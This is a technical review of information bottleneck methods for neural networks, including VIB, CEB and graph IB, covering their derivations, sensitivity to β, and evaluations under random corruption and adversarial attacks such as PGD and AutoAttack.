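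$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}[p(y|z)\,\|\,q(y|z)] + \beta\, D_{KL}[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)]$$

Training the decoder reduces the first part. When the prior is fixed, the second part shrinks only if the encoder's output moves closer to the prior.

The inequalities hold for averages over the true distribution, while training uses averages over a finite set of examples. A network that has memorised its training labels can reach near-zero cross-entropy on them and still predict new labels badly, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low value of the exact objective.

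### One training step

In their main experiment on MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a representation of $K = 256$ numbers. For each image, a training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each of the 256 numbers.
2. The program draws $\epsilon_k$ from a standard Gaussian for each one and sets $z_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k \epsilon_k$.
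3. The decoder, a single linear layer followed by a softmax, converts $z$ into ten class probabilities. The prediction loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed label.
4. The program computes the KL divergence from the means and standard deviations, multiplies it by β and adds it to the prediction loss.
5. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this sum, and the optimiser adjusts the weights of both networks.

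Step 2 is the reparameterisation trick, which writes the draw $z_k$ as $\mu_k + \sigma_k\epsilon_k$. The randomness is then in $\epsilon_k$, which doesn't depend on the weights, so $z_k$ can be differentiated with respect to them. If the program drew $z_k$ from the encoder's distribution instead, there would be no direct way to work out how the draw depends on the weights. One draw per image is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

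At β = 0.001 the network misclassified 1.13% of test digits, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar architecture. As β approached zero, training drove the standard deviations towards zero and the network became almost deterministic.

### How noise lowers the penalty

For a representation with one number, the KL penalty in bits is

$$D_{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big] = \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right)$$

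Suppose an encoder already ignores everything about a photograph except the species. It gives dogs a mean of 1 and cats a mean of −1, and the two are equally common. Adding noise by raising the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the penalty from 3.33 bits to 1.18. But the outputs for dogs and cats then begin to overlap, so the best decoder misclassifies 2.3% of photographs and the information about the species falls from 1 bit to 0.91.

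With the best decoder, the VIB loss favours the noisier of these two encoders once β exceeds about 0.04. The exact objective never does for β below 1. Since the encoder's output depends only on the species, $I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y)$, so the objective equals $(\beta - 1)\,I(Z;Y)$, which is lower for the encoder with more information. The two objectives disagree because VIB's prior is a single broad Gaussian. At the lower noise level, the representations form two narrow peaks that this prior describes poorly, and the penalty overstates the true information by 2.33 bits. At the higher noise level, the penalty overstates it by only 0.27 bits. VIB can therefore add noise that removes useful information even when no nuisance information remains.

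Gaussian noise can also be the wrong kind to add. Tavakoli and Bose analyse a label that is the product of two random signs, with the label flipped 10% of the time. The best compressed code is the product with its sign flipped at random some of the time. They prove that adding Gaussian noise to the product is strictly worse for every positive β below 0.64, even with a perfect decoder and the exact compression term.

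### A separate prior for each class

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, starts from a conflict within the ordinary objective. Because $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, the compression term splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)$$

The objective rewards $I(Z;Y)$ in its prediction term and penalises the same information in its compression term. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only the second part, the information about the input that the label does not account for:

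$$\min_{p(z|x)} \; I(Z;X|Y) - \gamma\, I(Z;Y)$$

With exact mutual informations, the CEB objective has the same solutions as the ordinary objective when $\gamma = (1-\beta)/\beta$, so $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$. CEB directly penalises $I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y)$, which is also Achille and Soatto's upper bound on how much the representation can reveal about noise that is independent of the label.

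The two methods differ once bounds replace the exact terms. CEB uses a learned prior $b(z|y)$ for each class, and the same KL argument gives

$$I(Z;X|Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}[p(z|x)\,\|\,b(z|y)]$$

In the dog and cat example, one prior can be centred at 1 and the other at −1, each with the same spread as the encoder's output. The penalty is then zero at either noise level, which is correct because the representation contains nothing about the photograph beyond the animal's species. Even if VIB's single prior matched $p(z)$ exactly, the penalty would be $I(Z;X)$, which exceeds $I(Z;X|Y)$ by the information $Z$ contains about the label.

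*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) describes CEB as a tighter approximation to the information bottleneck for this reason. But the comparison assumes VIB's usual single-Gaussian prior. If VIB's prior instead mixed CEB's class distributions in the right proportions, its compression gap would be no larger than CEB's.

Their implementation changes an existing classifier very little. They replace its final layer with one that outputs $d$ numbers, $f(x)$, add Gaussian noise with variance 1, and put a linear classifier on top. Each class has one learned mean $\mu_y$, and the penalty averages $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2$, which pulls the representations of each class towards a common point. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) estimates the class priors from each training batch instead of learning them.

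The CEB penalty is also easier to interpret. A VIB penalty of 4 bits could mean that the representation contains 4 bits about the label, that it contains some nuisance information, or that the prior fits badly. The ideal CEB penalty is zero whenever the input determines the label, and Fischer uses the penalty to measure how much more the representation could be compressed.

### Other ways to bound the terms

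Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2019), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, keep the cross-entropy bound but do without a prior. If the encoder adds Gaussian noise to $f(x)$, then across $n$ training examples the representation follows a mixture of $n$ Gaussians. They bound the compression term using the divergences between every pair of them. When all have the same variance, the bound is

$$I(Z;X) \le -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

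In the dog and cat example this gives almost 1 bit at both noise levels, much closer to the true values of 1 and 0.91 than VIB's 3.33 and 1.18. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size, while VIB's grows in proportion to it. If the starting noise level is too small, the gradient of the compression term almost vanishes and the network cannot learn to compress, and if it is too large, the noise overwhelms the prediction loss and the network can collapse to a constant representation.

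Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert compared their method with VIB at equal compression, squaring the compression term in both. On MNIST test digits, their method retained 2.99 bits of information about the label and VIB retained 2.88. They found similar advantages on clothing images and house prices.

Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, replace the bound on the prediction term. They train a discriminator to tell real pairs of representation and label from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If the representation contains no information about the label, the discriminator can do no better than chance. The better it does, the more information about the label the representation must contain.

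The Jensen–Shannon divergence makes this precise. It measures how far two distributions are from their average, and here it compares the distribution of real pairs with that of shuffled ones. Writing it as $I_{JS}$ and the discriminator's cross-entropy as $L_D$, Dorent and colleagues prove

$$\Xi(\ln 2 - L_D) \le \Xi(I_{JS}) \le I(Z;Y)$$

where $\Xi$ is a fixed increasing function. For a perfect code of ten equally common digits, a tenth of the shuffled pairs still match by chance, so the best possible discriminator has a loss of 0.168 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). $\Xi$ converts this into 3.32 bits, which is exactly the true value. Since $\Xi$ is increasing, training can simply minimise the discriminator's loss, with the encoder and the discriminator working towards the same goal.

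The bound can be loose for other distributions. In tests on Gaussian variables that shared 2 nats of information, it was too low by 0.64 nats in five dimensions and by 1.42 nats in 100, although its estimates varied little. The ordinary cross-entropy bound becomes exact for any distribution if the decoder is perfect, so the reason to use the new bound is that it may train better networks.

On MNIST, Dorent and colleagues report 98.8% accuracy with the new bound, compared with 97.6% for VIB and 97.2% for the nonlinear information bottleneck, and much larger gains on adversarially altered digits. But Alemi and colleagues' VIB network had reached 98.9% on clean digits, so differences in architecture and tuning can matter as much as the choice of bound. The nonlinear method estimates the compression term more closely than VIB but was less accurate in Dorent and colleagues' comparison, so a closer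 estimate does not always produce a more accurate classifier.

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) subtracts an extra term from the VIB loss, the smaller of $H(Y)$ and the average entropy of the classifier's predictions. The resulting loss is closer to the exact objective than the usual one, which omits $H(Y)$. However, subtracting the constant $H(Y)$ itself would give a bound at least as tight without affecting training. In practice, the new term favours less confident predictions.

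### Sensitivity to β

Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that when the input determines the label, the exact solution is the same for every β between 0 and 1. Trained networks are far more sensitive to β. In Alemi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the error rate rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, where the representation could no longer hold the 3.32 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at settings equivalent to β between 0.007 and 0.73. Only the networks at 0.27 or below learned anything. Fischer and Alemi attribute the failures to limited model capacity, since larger networks could train under stronger compression.

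The range of useful β values can be narrow. *WaterVIB* (2026) applies VIB to invisible watermarks, which hide a message in an image, and measures the share of message bits that come out wrong after an AI tool has reprocessed the image. Raising β from 0 to 0.00015 cut this error rate from 20.9% to 11.6%, but it rose sharply when β exceeded 0.0002. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) varied β and the noise level together and found that the best β can also depend on noise unseen during training. Label noise adds a further constraint. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) reports a setting with half the labels corrupted in which VIB failed to train even at β = 0.01.

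Searching for a good β takes a lot of computation because each value normally requires training a new network. Tavakoli and Bose instead train one classifier without compression, freeze it, and then fit a small compressor and decoder to its class probabilities for each β. They prove that this loses nothing when the quantities are computed exactly, provided the frozen classifier's output retains all the information about the label and the compressor is unrestricted. Across four image collections and eight values of β, their method averaged 65.6% accuracy with about an eighth of the computation used by separately trained VIB networks, which averaged 57.3%. Most of the advantage appeared under strong compression, where the VIB networks collapsed.

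### Weak features that compression removes

VIB penalises information equally in every dimension of the representation. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* that it therefore removes weak but useful features along with the noise.

The exact solution for Gaussian variables, which Tavakoli and Bose restate, helps show when this happens. The input splits into independent features, each with a correlation $\rho_i$ to a matching part of the target, and the optimal encoder keeps a feature only if $\beta < \rho_i^2$. At β = 0.1 it discards a feature with a correlation of 0.3. Pure noise has a correlation of zero, so any positive β removes it, and a β below 0.09 would also keep the weak feature. With few examples this no longer works, because noise appears correlated with the target by chance. Among 30 examples, chance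 correlations of around 0.2 are common, and no β can separate them from a real feature of the same strength.

Ning and colleagues' method, AdverISF, uses two encoders. One produces a task representation, as VIB does. The other takes both the input and the task representation and produces a noise representation under much weaker compression. A discriminator compares real pairs of the two representations with shuffled pairs, much as in Dorent and colleagues' method. Here, however, the encoders train against the discriminator until real and shuffled pairs are hard to distinguish and the two representations are close to independent.

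An encoder that output random numbers unrelated to the input would also pass this test. To prevent that, another network predicts the target from both representations, which pushes the noise encoder to capture whatever predictive information the task encoder missed. A second layer then extracts more task features from the noise representation. The final prediction uses the task features from both layers.

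The table gives the $R^2$ on test data for the version that trains the two layers one after the other. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Task and training data | Ordinary network | VIB | AdverISF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, 30 examples | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.526 |
| Concrete strength, 100 examples | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.669 |
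| Concrete strength, 500 examples | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| Synthetic data, 10% | 0.201 | 0.159 | 0.251 |
| Synthetic data, 70% | 0.468 | 0.478 | 0.565 |
| Cement recipes, 70% | −1.559 | 0.617 | 0.882 |

The gain on concrete is large with 30 examples and small with 100, and it becomes a loss with 500. This fits the idea that weak features and noise are hardest to tell apart when data are scarce. The cement result, which looks the most impressive, comes from a test set of only nine new recipes. Training both layers together raised the score on those recipes to 0.897. On the validation recipes, VIB scored 0.812 and the jointly trained AdverISF scored 0.808.

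The synthetic data provide less evidence about input noise than their purpose suggests. Ning and colleagues built each input as a linear mixture of 13 random numbers and added noise only to the target, so the task mainly tests whether a network can find weak signals.

In the ablations, removing the second layer hurt performance most, while removing the discriminator mainly made results vary more between runs when data was scarce. Recovering discarded features may therefore matter more than forcing the two representations apart. AdverISF also has more settings to tune than VIB, including a separate compression weight for each encoder. On the synthetic data, a weight of 0.1 in the second layer was enough to make $R^2$ negative.

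## What tests on corrupted and adversarial inputs show

Losing some weak features may be acceptable if compression makes a network more reliable on noisy inputs. Researchers test this by corrupting images either at random or with changes computed to fool the network. Scores on random corruption are fairly easy to interpret because the corruption does not depend on the network. A high score against an attack can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack failed to find its weaknesses.

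### Random corruption

Fischer and Alemi trained 86 ImageNet classifiers for their 2020 study, six with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and 80 with versions of the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB). The networks also differed in depth, width and whether training used AutoAugment, a set of automatic image changes such as rotations and colour shifts. On the 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for ImageNet, larger networks and AutoAugment both reduced errors, and CEB reduced them further. CEB also raised accuracy on clean photographs by 1.2% to 1.8%.

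The comparison is somewhat biased towards CEB, because Fischer and Alemi trained each ordinary network once but trained each CEB version at ten compression strengths and highlighted the one with the best accuracy on clean test images. They did not choose it for its accuracy on corrupted images, so selection probably doesn't explain all of CEB's gain on those images.

They also compared the mean corruption error of two CEB networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This score divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of a reference network and averages the results, so lower is better. It was 61.2 with weak compression (equivalent to β = 0.007) and 52.0 with strong compression (β = 0.5), a reduction of 15%. Both networks had the advantage of AutoAugment, which changes brightness and contrast and so overlaps with two of the corruptions. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only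 two networks and the main set of CIFAR-10 networks in the same paper failed to learn at β = 0.5.

In October 2026, a team at Fudan University tested SCIB, a similar method for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous values. Like CEB, SCIB gives each class its own learned prior. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* reports its accuracy under three kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. Gaussian noise brightens or darkens each pixel by a random amount, and Rayleigh noise only brightens them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

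| Noise | Level | No bottleneck | VIB | SCIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper | 10% of pixels | 88.4 | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 30% of pixels | 85.6 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Rayleigh | 0.25 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| Rayleigh | 1.0 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 66.5 |

The team ran the same six noise settings on two other image collections. Across all three collections, SCIB beat the network without a bottleneck in all 18 cases and had the highest score of six methods in 15. Its average gain over no bottleneck was only slightly larger at the severe noise levels (1.5 percentage points) than at the mild ones (1.3), although the paper describes the advantage as more evident under stronger noise. VIB helped less, and with severe Rayleigh noise on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, it scored half a percentage point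 below the network without a bottleneck.

In the paper's attack experiments, SCIB also lowered accuracy on clean images, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 points on CIFAR-100. These drops are larger than its average gains under noise. Oddly, SCIB scored slightly higher with a tenth of the pixels corrupted (90.0%) than on clean images (89.7%), so the two experiments may have differed in more than the noise. If the networks in the noise tests had trained on similar noise, those tests would have been much easier.

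The Fudan team also tested noise that arises inside the network. When they disturbed the internal state of the spiking units, SCIB had the best accuracy on CIFAR-100 at both noise levels, but on CIFAR-10 it was almost level with VIB. When they added severe noise to the weight updates during training, SCIB scored about 0.9 points above the second-best method on CIFAR-100. Stronger compression made SCIB less accurate when the noise affected the units' internal state. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell steadily at every level of this noise as β rose from 0.2 to 1.0. This may be because the noise is not part of the input, so discarding more input information cannot remove it.

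The evidence supports a modest benefit against random corruption, both mild and severe. The effect on clean images depends on the method and the network, since CEB raised clean accuracy on ImageNet and SCIB lowered it on smaller images.

### Early results under attack

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the network's prediction worse. The fast gradient sign (FGS) attack changes every pixel by the full permitted amount $b$ in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

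$$x^{t+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

If a step moves a pixel more than $b$ from its original value, the projection brings it back within that limit. PGD normally starts from a random point within the limit, and an attacker can restart it from several points and keep the most harmful result. Other versions limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the L2 norm) instead of the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm).

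Alemi and colleagues attacked their VIB networks in 2016 using the first 1,000 MNIST test images. FGS cut an ordinary network's accuracy to about 5% with changes of 0.35 per pixel and to about 1% with changes of 0.5. VIB networks did better, and their advantage grew with β. All the networks classified more than 98.4% of the unaltered digits correctly.

They also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which runs an optimiser to find the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that alters the prediction. It fooled the ordinary network every time, but VIB networks stayed significantly more accurate over a broad range of β. When they used it to try to make the networks classify ten images of 0 as 1, it often ran out of iterations against networks with a larger β. When it did succeed against them, it had to make larger changes.

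Compression cannot explain all of this resistance, because VIB networks with almost no compression also did surprisingly well. A network with β = 10⁻¹¹ performed the same as one with β = 0. Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the combination of a Gaussian encoder and a softmax, which behaves approximately like a quadratic classifier and can be more robust than a linear one.

On ImageNet, the goal of the same attack was to get 30 correctly classified photographs labelled as a soccer ball. It always succeeded against ordinary networks but failed on 13 of the photographs against VIB. It still changed VIB's prediction for all 30, so an attacker who would accept any wrong label would have succeeded every time.

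Fischer and Alemi reported much stronger results for CEB on CIFAR-10. They compared it with adversarial training, the standard defence, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, an ordinary network had 8% accuracy. Many CEB networks did better than a network adversarially trained on this type of attack, and robustness generally increased with compression.

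Under an L2 attack, CEB networks exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary network and 45.7% for the adversarially trained one. On clean images, the CEB networks scored between 93.9% and 95.1%, close to the ordinary network's 94.4%, while the adversarially trained network scored 87.3%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to an unfamiliar attack, and stressed the value of defences that do not require knowing the attack in advance.

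There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. On the L2 attack, an undefended network beat the adversarially trained one by 20 points, which could mean that the attack was too weak to expose the undefended network's vulnerability. The L∞ results also depended on removing batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. CEB networks rarely scored above 10% with those layers in place, and it isn't obvious why a benefit from compression would depend on removing them.

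### Gradient obfuscation

A gradient attack succeeds only if the gradient leads towards a harmful change to the image. In some networks, almost every image has a harmful change close by, but the gradient doesn't lead to it. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation or gradient masking. Such a network looks robust when tested with gradient attacks, but a better search method can find the harmful changes.

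*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists the three forms that Athalye and colleagues identified in 2018:

- Shattered gradients are missing or misleading, for example because part of the network is not smooth.
- Stochastic gradients change from one calculation to the next because the network is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to be useful.

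VIB's random encoder can produce stochastic gradients, but an attacker can reduce the noise in them by averaging over many draws, so Alemi and colleagues used 12. Fischer and Alemi removed the encoder's noise when they tested CEB, so randomness cannot account for its high scores.

Gradients can also vanish when a network is extremely confident. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the cross-entropy is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that class's raw score is $p - 1$. At $p = 0.99999999$, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to 1 and this gradient to zero. The gradient then gives the attack no direction for lowering the correct class's score, even if a small change to the image would do it.

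*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that scores under PGD are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. To reduce this problem, Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack in 2020, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they retested more than 50 defended networks and measured lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. One of the four attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as a reason that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate an AutoAttack score.

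### The 2021 re-evaluation

Korshunova and Stutz tested VIB and CEB for gradient obfuscation in 2021. Alemi, a co-author of both earlier papers, also co-wrote this one.

They first rebuilt the MNIST experiment with FGS and again found large gains for VIB, although the best value of β was 0.01 instead of 0.1. But VIB networks scored above 10% even when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5, which is too high to be genuine. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so an attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same shade of grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten digits. A more harmful change must therefore have existed, and the gradient had not led to it.

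Korshunova and Stutz then attacked the β = 0.01 networks with 40 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.2. As they increased the number of random restarts, accuracy under attack fell to zero. With a limit of 0.1 and enough restarts, the VIB networks were less robust than an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and Stutz trained each version of CEB with ten random seeds and began with a standard 20-step PGD attack from a single start. Some of their ordinary, undefended networks beat the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained network. They took this as a warning about using PGD to test networks whose gradients may be unreliable. As on MNIST, adding restarts greatly reduced CEB's scores.

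They then ran three stronger attacks in sequence, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel:

1. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, used the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps from each of five starts.
2. AutoPGD ran again with the same number of steps and starts, but with a loss based on the differences between the network's raw class scores. This loss can still give a useful gradient when the class probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.
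3. MultiTargeted, which aims at particular wrong classes, ran for 200 steps from each of ten starts.

Every ordinary network fell to zero accuracy. The best CEB network, trained at the equivalent of β = 0.12, kept 15.8%, but scores varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed. These figures exclude training runs that had collapsed to guessing, and the remaining networks all classified more than 90% of clean images correctly. Korshunova and Stutz could not identify the exact cause of the variation, but suggested that some of it might come from the attack itself, since all three attack methods follow gradients. The 15.8% is therefore an upper limit on that network's robustness, which a better attack might lower.

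They also plotted how the best CEB network's loss changed around individual test images. The surfaces were largely flat, which explains why attacks using cross-entropy had struggled. Adversarially trained networks typically have smooth, sloping surfaces. The CEB objective does not penalise mistakes on slightly altered images, so training can place a decision boundary close to an image.

Korshunova and Stutz concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of bottleneck methods. They considered their own experiments inconclusive on whether the methods are better than no defence. The 15.8% score may reflect a real gain, but if so, training does not produce it reliably.

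### When VIB relies on fragile features

Korshunova and Stutz also built a problem with two features, small enough to inspect directly. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature lies between 0 and 10 when the label is +1 and between −10 and 0 when it is −1, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. A change of at most 1 can reverse the sign of the second feature, while reversing the first usually takes a much larger change.

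The exact objective favours the robust feature here. The sign of the first feature contains the full 1 bit of information about the label. Also keeping the sign of the second would raise the compression term from 1 bit to 1.47 bits without adding information about the label, so any positive β favours keeping only the first sign.

However, the trained VIB classifier also used the second feature, and a simple attack that moved this feature by 1 against the label could make it misclassify inputs. For example, suppose a classifier adds the first feature to three times the second and predicts the sign of the result. An input labelled +1 with features 1 and 0.5 scores 2.5. Moving the second feature to −0.5 changes the score to −0.5 and the prediction to −1, although the first feature still gives the correct label. Korshunova and Stutz suggest several possible causes, including the training algorithm,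 the approximate objective and the conflict between its two terms, but they did not establish which was responsible.

In another toy problem, taken from earlier work, even the exact objective favours fragile features. One feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features each equal 0.3 times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time, but an attacker can reverse this relationship by shifting each feature by 0.6. The same shift cannot change the sign of the single feature.

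Korshunova and Stutz expected compression to make the network focus on the single feature. But the sign of the sum and the single feature each take 1 bit to store, and the sign of the sum contains 0.99 bits about the label, while the single feature contains 0.71. The exact objective therefore ranks the sign of the sum higher, because it does not measure how far an attacker must move the features. VIB appeared more robust than a linear classifier on this problem, but only when it predicted from random draws. The advantage disappeared with the mean representation, which suggests that it came from the noise and not from a better choice of features.

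### Attacks since 2021

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, acknowledged the problem of obfuscated gradients and compared VIB with adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD on MNIST, VIB was 41.8% accurate and a network adversarially trained on the same attack was 69.8% accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the figures were 4.0% and 41.9%. On clean images, VIB was more accurate than the adversarially trained network, by about 5 points on MNIST and 7 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper's own method, which adds a penalty meant to separate an image's content from its style, raised VIB's accuracy under attack to 53.7% on MNIST and 14.1% on Fashion-MNIST, still well below adversarial training.

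Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025), in *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, compared networks that differed only in their training objective. They trained networks with VIB, CEB and their own variant, SVIB, which adds a reward for less confident predictions. They used ImageNet photographs and film reviews, with five runs for each setting. All three methods mostly lowered accuracy on clean inputs but significantly improved it under attack. SVIB was consistently more accurate than VIB and CEB on clean inputs, and it matched or beat them on every attack except Carlini and Wagner's.

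The image attacks in this study were FGS and a targeted version of Carlini and Wagner's, without the restarts that had shown VIB to be vulnerable in 2021. The text attacks are more informative because they work by replacing characters or words and measuring how the network's output changes, so obfuscated gradients would not stop them. But every network used the same frozen encoder from an ordinary classifier, and only the later layers were trained on the new objectives. The study therefore doesn't test networks trained entirely with a bottleneck.

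In 2025, Dorent and colleagues reported two sets of results for their Jensen–Shannon bound on MNIST digits under attacks of three sizes. The less favourable set gave these accuracies under attack, in per cent.

| Change per pixel | VIB | Jensen–Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 94.6 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 89.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 86.1 |

The gain is largest for the largest changes to the input, and the method did not use adversarial training. But the attack took only one gradient step, like the FGS attack to which VIB had appeared robust in 2016. If a network's accuracy barely falls as the changes grow, the network may be robust, or its gradients may not be useful to the attack. Distinguishing between these explanations requires stronger attacks with several restarts.

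The Fudan team did not use adversarial training either. They attacked their spiking networks with FGS, seven-step PGD and a variant of PGD that starts from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0.8% for an ordinary spiking network and 47.6% for SCIB. With a limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.02% and 26.7%. On CIFAR-100, SCIB kept only 6.3% accuracy at the larger limit.

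Results from gradient attacks are especially hard to interpret for spiking networks. A unit either fires or does not, so its output has no useful gradient, and the attack has to use a smooth approximation instead. If the approximation is poor, the attack may miss input changes that would fool the network. The paper tests SCIB with a seven-step gradient attack and no gradient-free attack, which is not enough to rule this out. It presents SCIB's robustness as a by-product of compression, not as a replacement for adversarial training.

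Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues ran the strongest recent test in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (July 2026), using AutoAttack on networks that had all been trained on adversarial examples. In distillation, a smaller student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. Information bottleneck distillation (IBD), an earlier method, uses the teacher's predictions for the prediction term and replaces the bound on the compression term with a penalty on differences between the student's and teacher's internal features. Takahashi and colleagues added a second teacher, trained only on clean images, to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training reduces.

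The table gives their results in per cent. RSLAD is a method of robust distillation that does not use the information bottleneck.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 47.8 | 56.2 | 25.5 |
| RSLAD | 83.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 28.4 |
| IBD, one teacher | 83.6 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 29.0 |
| IBD, two teachers | 84.0 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 28.8 |

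The second teacher mainly improved clean accuracy, by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. It changed the scores under AutoAttack by no more than 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and made training take about one and a half times as long. One-teacher IBD and RSLAD also differ by less than one point. Methods without a bottleneck already achieved nearly all the robustness in the table, and Takahashi and colleagues cite research that attributes this robustness to adversarial training, with distillation passing it on to the student.

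These experiments therefore do not show that compression alone protects strongly against worst-case attacks. That fits the theory, since an objective built from averages does not limit errors on inputs that an attacker chooses. The large gains without adversarial training were measured under attacks that cannot rule out gradient obfuscation, and the high scores under AutoAttack come from networks that also used adversarial training. A stronger case for compression would require networks that differ only in the compression term, tested over many random seeds with AutoAttack, including its gradient-free component.

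## Filtering noisy edges and features in graphs

In a graph, the edges are part of the input, so a false edge is input noise. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck*, extended the information bottleneck objective to cover this noise. Their method, the graph information bottleneck (GIB), limits how much information a graph neural network takes from the edges and from the node features, such as the words in each paper of a citation network.

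### Why graphs need a different derivation

VIB's bounds are averages over examples, which training estimates by treating each example, such as a photograph, as an independent draw from $p(x,y)$. In a citation network, a paper resembles the papers it cites in field and vocabulary, so the papers are not independent draws. There is usually only one network to train on, which amounts to a single draw from the distribution of possible networks.

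Edges are also discrete (either present or absent), so VIB cannot add Gaussian noise to them and use the gradient to adjust the amount, as it can with continuous values.

Message passing spreads errors between examples in a graph, whereas a blurred photograph affects only its own representation. Suppose a false citation joins a biology paper to a physics paper. After one layer, the biology paper's representation contains some of the physics paper's vocabulary. After two layers, so do the representations of the biology paper's other neighbours, even if their own citations are correct.

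### The graph objective and its bounds

Wu and colleagues write the whole input as $\mathcal{D} = (A, X)$, where the matrix $A$ records which nodes share an edge and $X$ now means only the node features. After $L$ layers the network has a representation $Z_X^{(L)}$ of the nodes, and GIB minimises

$$-I(Y;Z_X^{(L)}) + \beta\, I(\mathcal{D};Z_X^{(L)})$$

To make this tractable, the method assumes local dependence: given the data within a certain number of hops of a node, the rest of the graph is independent of that node. The network can then build its representations in local steps. Layer $l$ first samples a refined set of edges, $Z_A^{(l)}$, using the original edges to determine the candidate neighbours and the previous layer's representations to select among them. It then computes new node representations, $Z_X^{(l)}$, by passing messages only along the refined edges.

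The last layer receives information about the graph only through the previous layer's representations and its own refined edges. By the data-processing inequality, limiting the information in those two variables limits the compression term. The chain rule splits that information into parts, and a prior $q$ replaces each distribution that nobody can compute, as in VIB. The result is

$$I(\mathcal{D};Z_X^{(L)}) \le \sum_{l \in S_A} C_A^{(l)} + \sum_{l \in S_X} C_X^{(l)}$$

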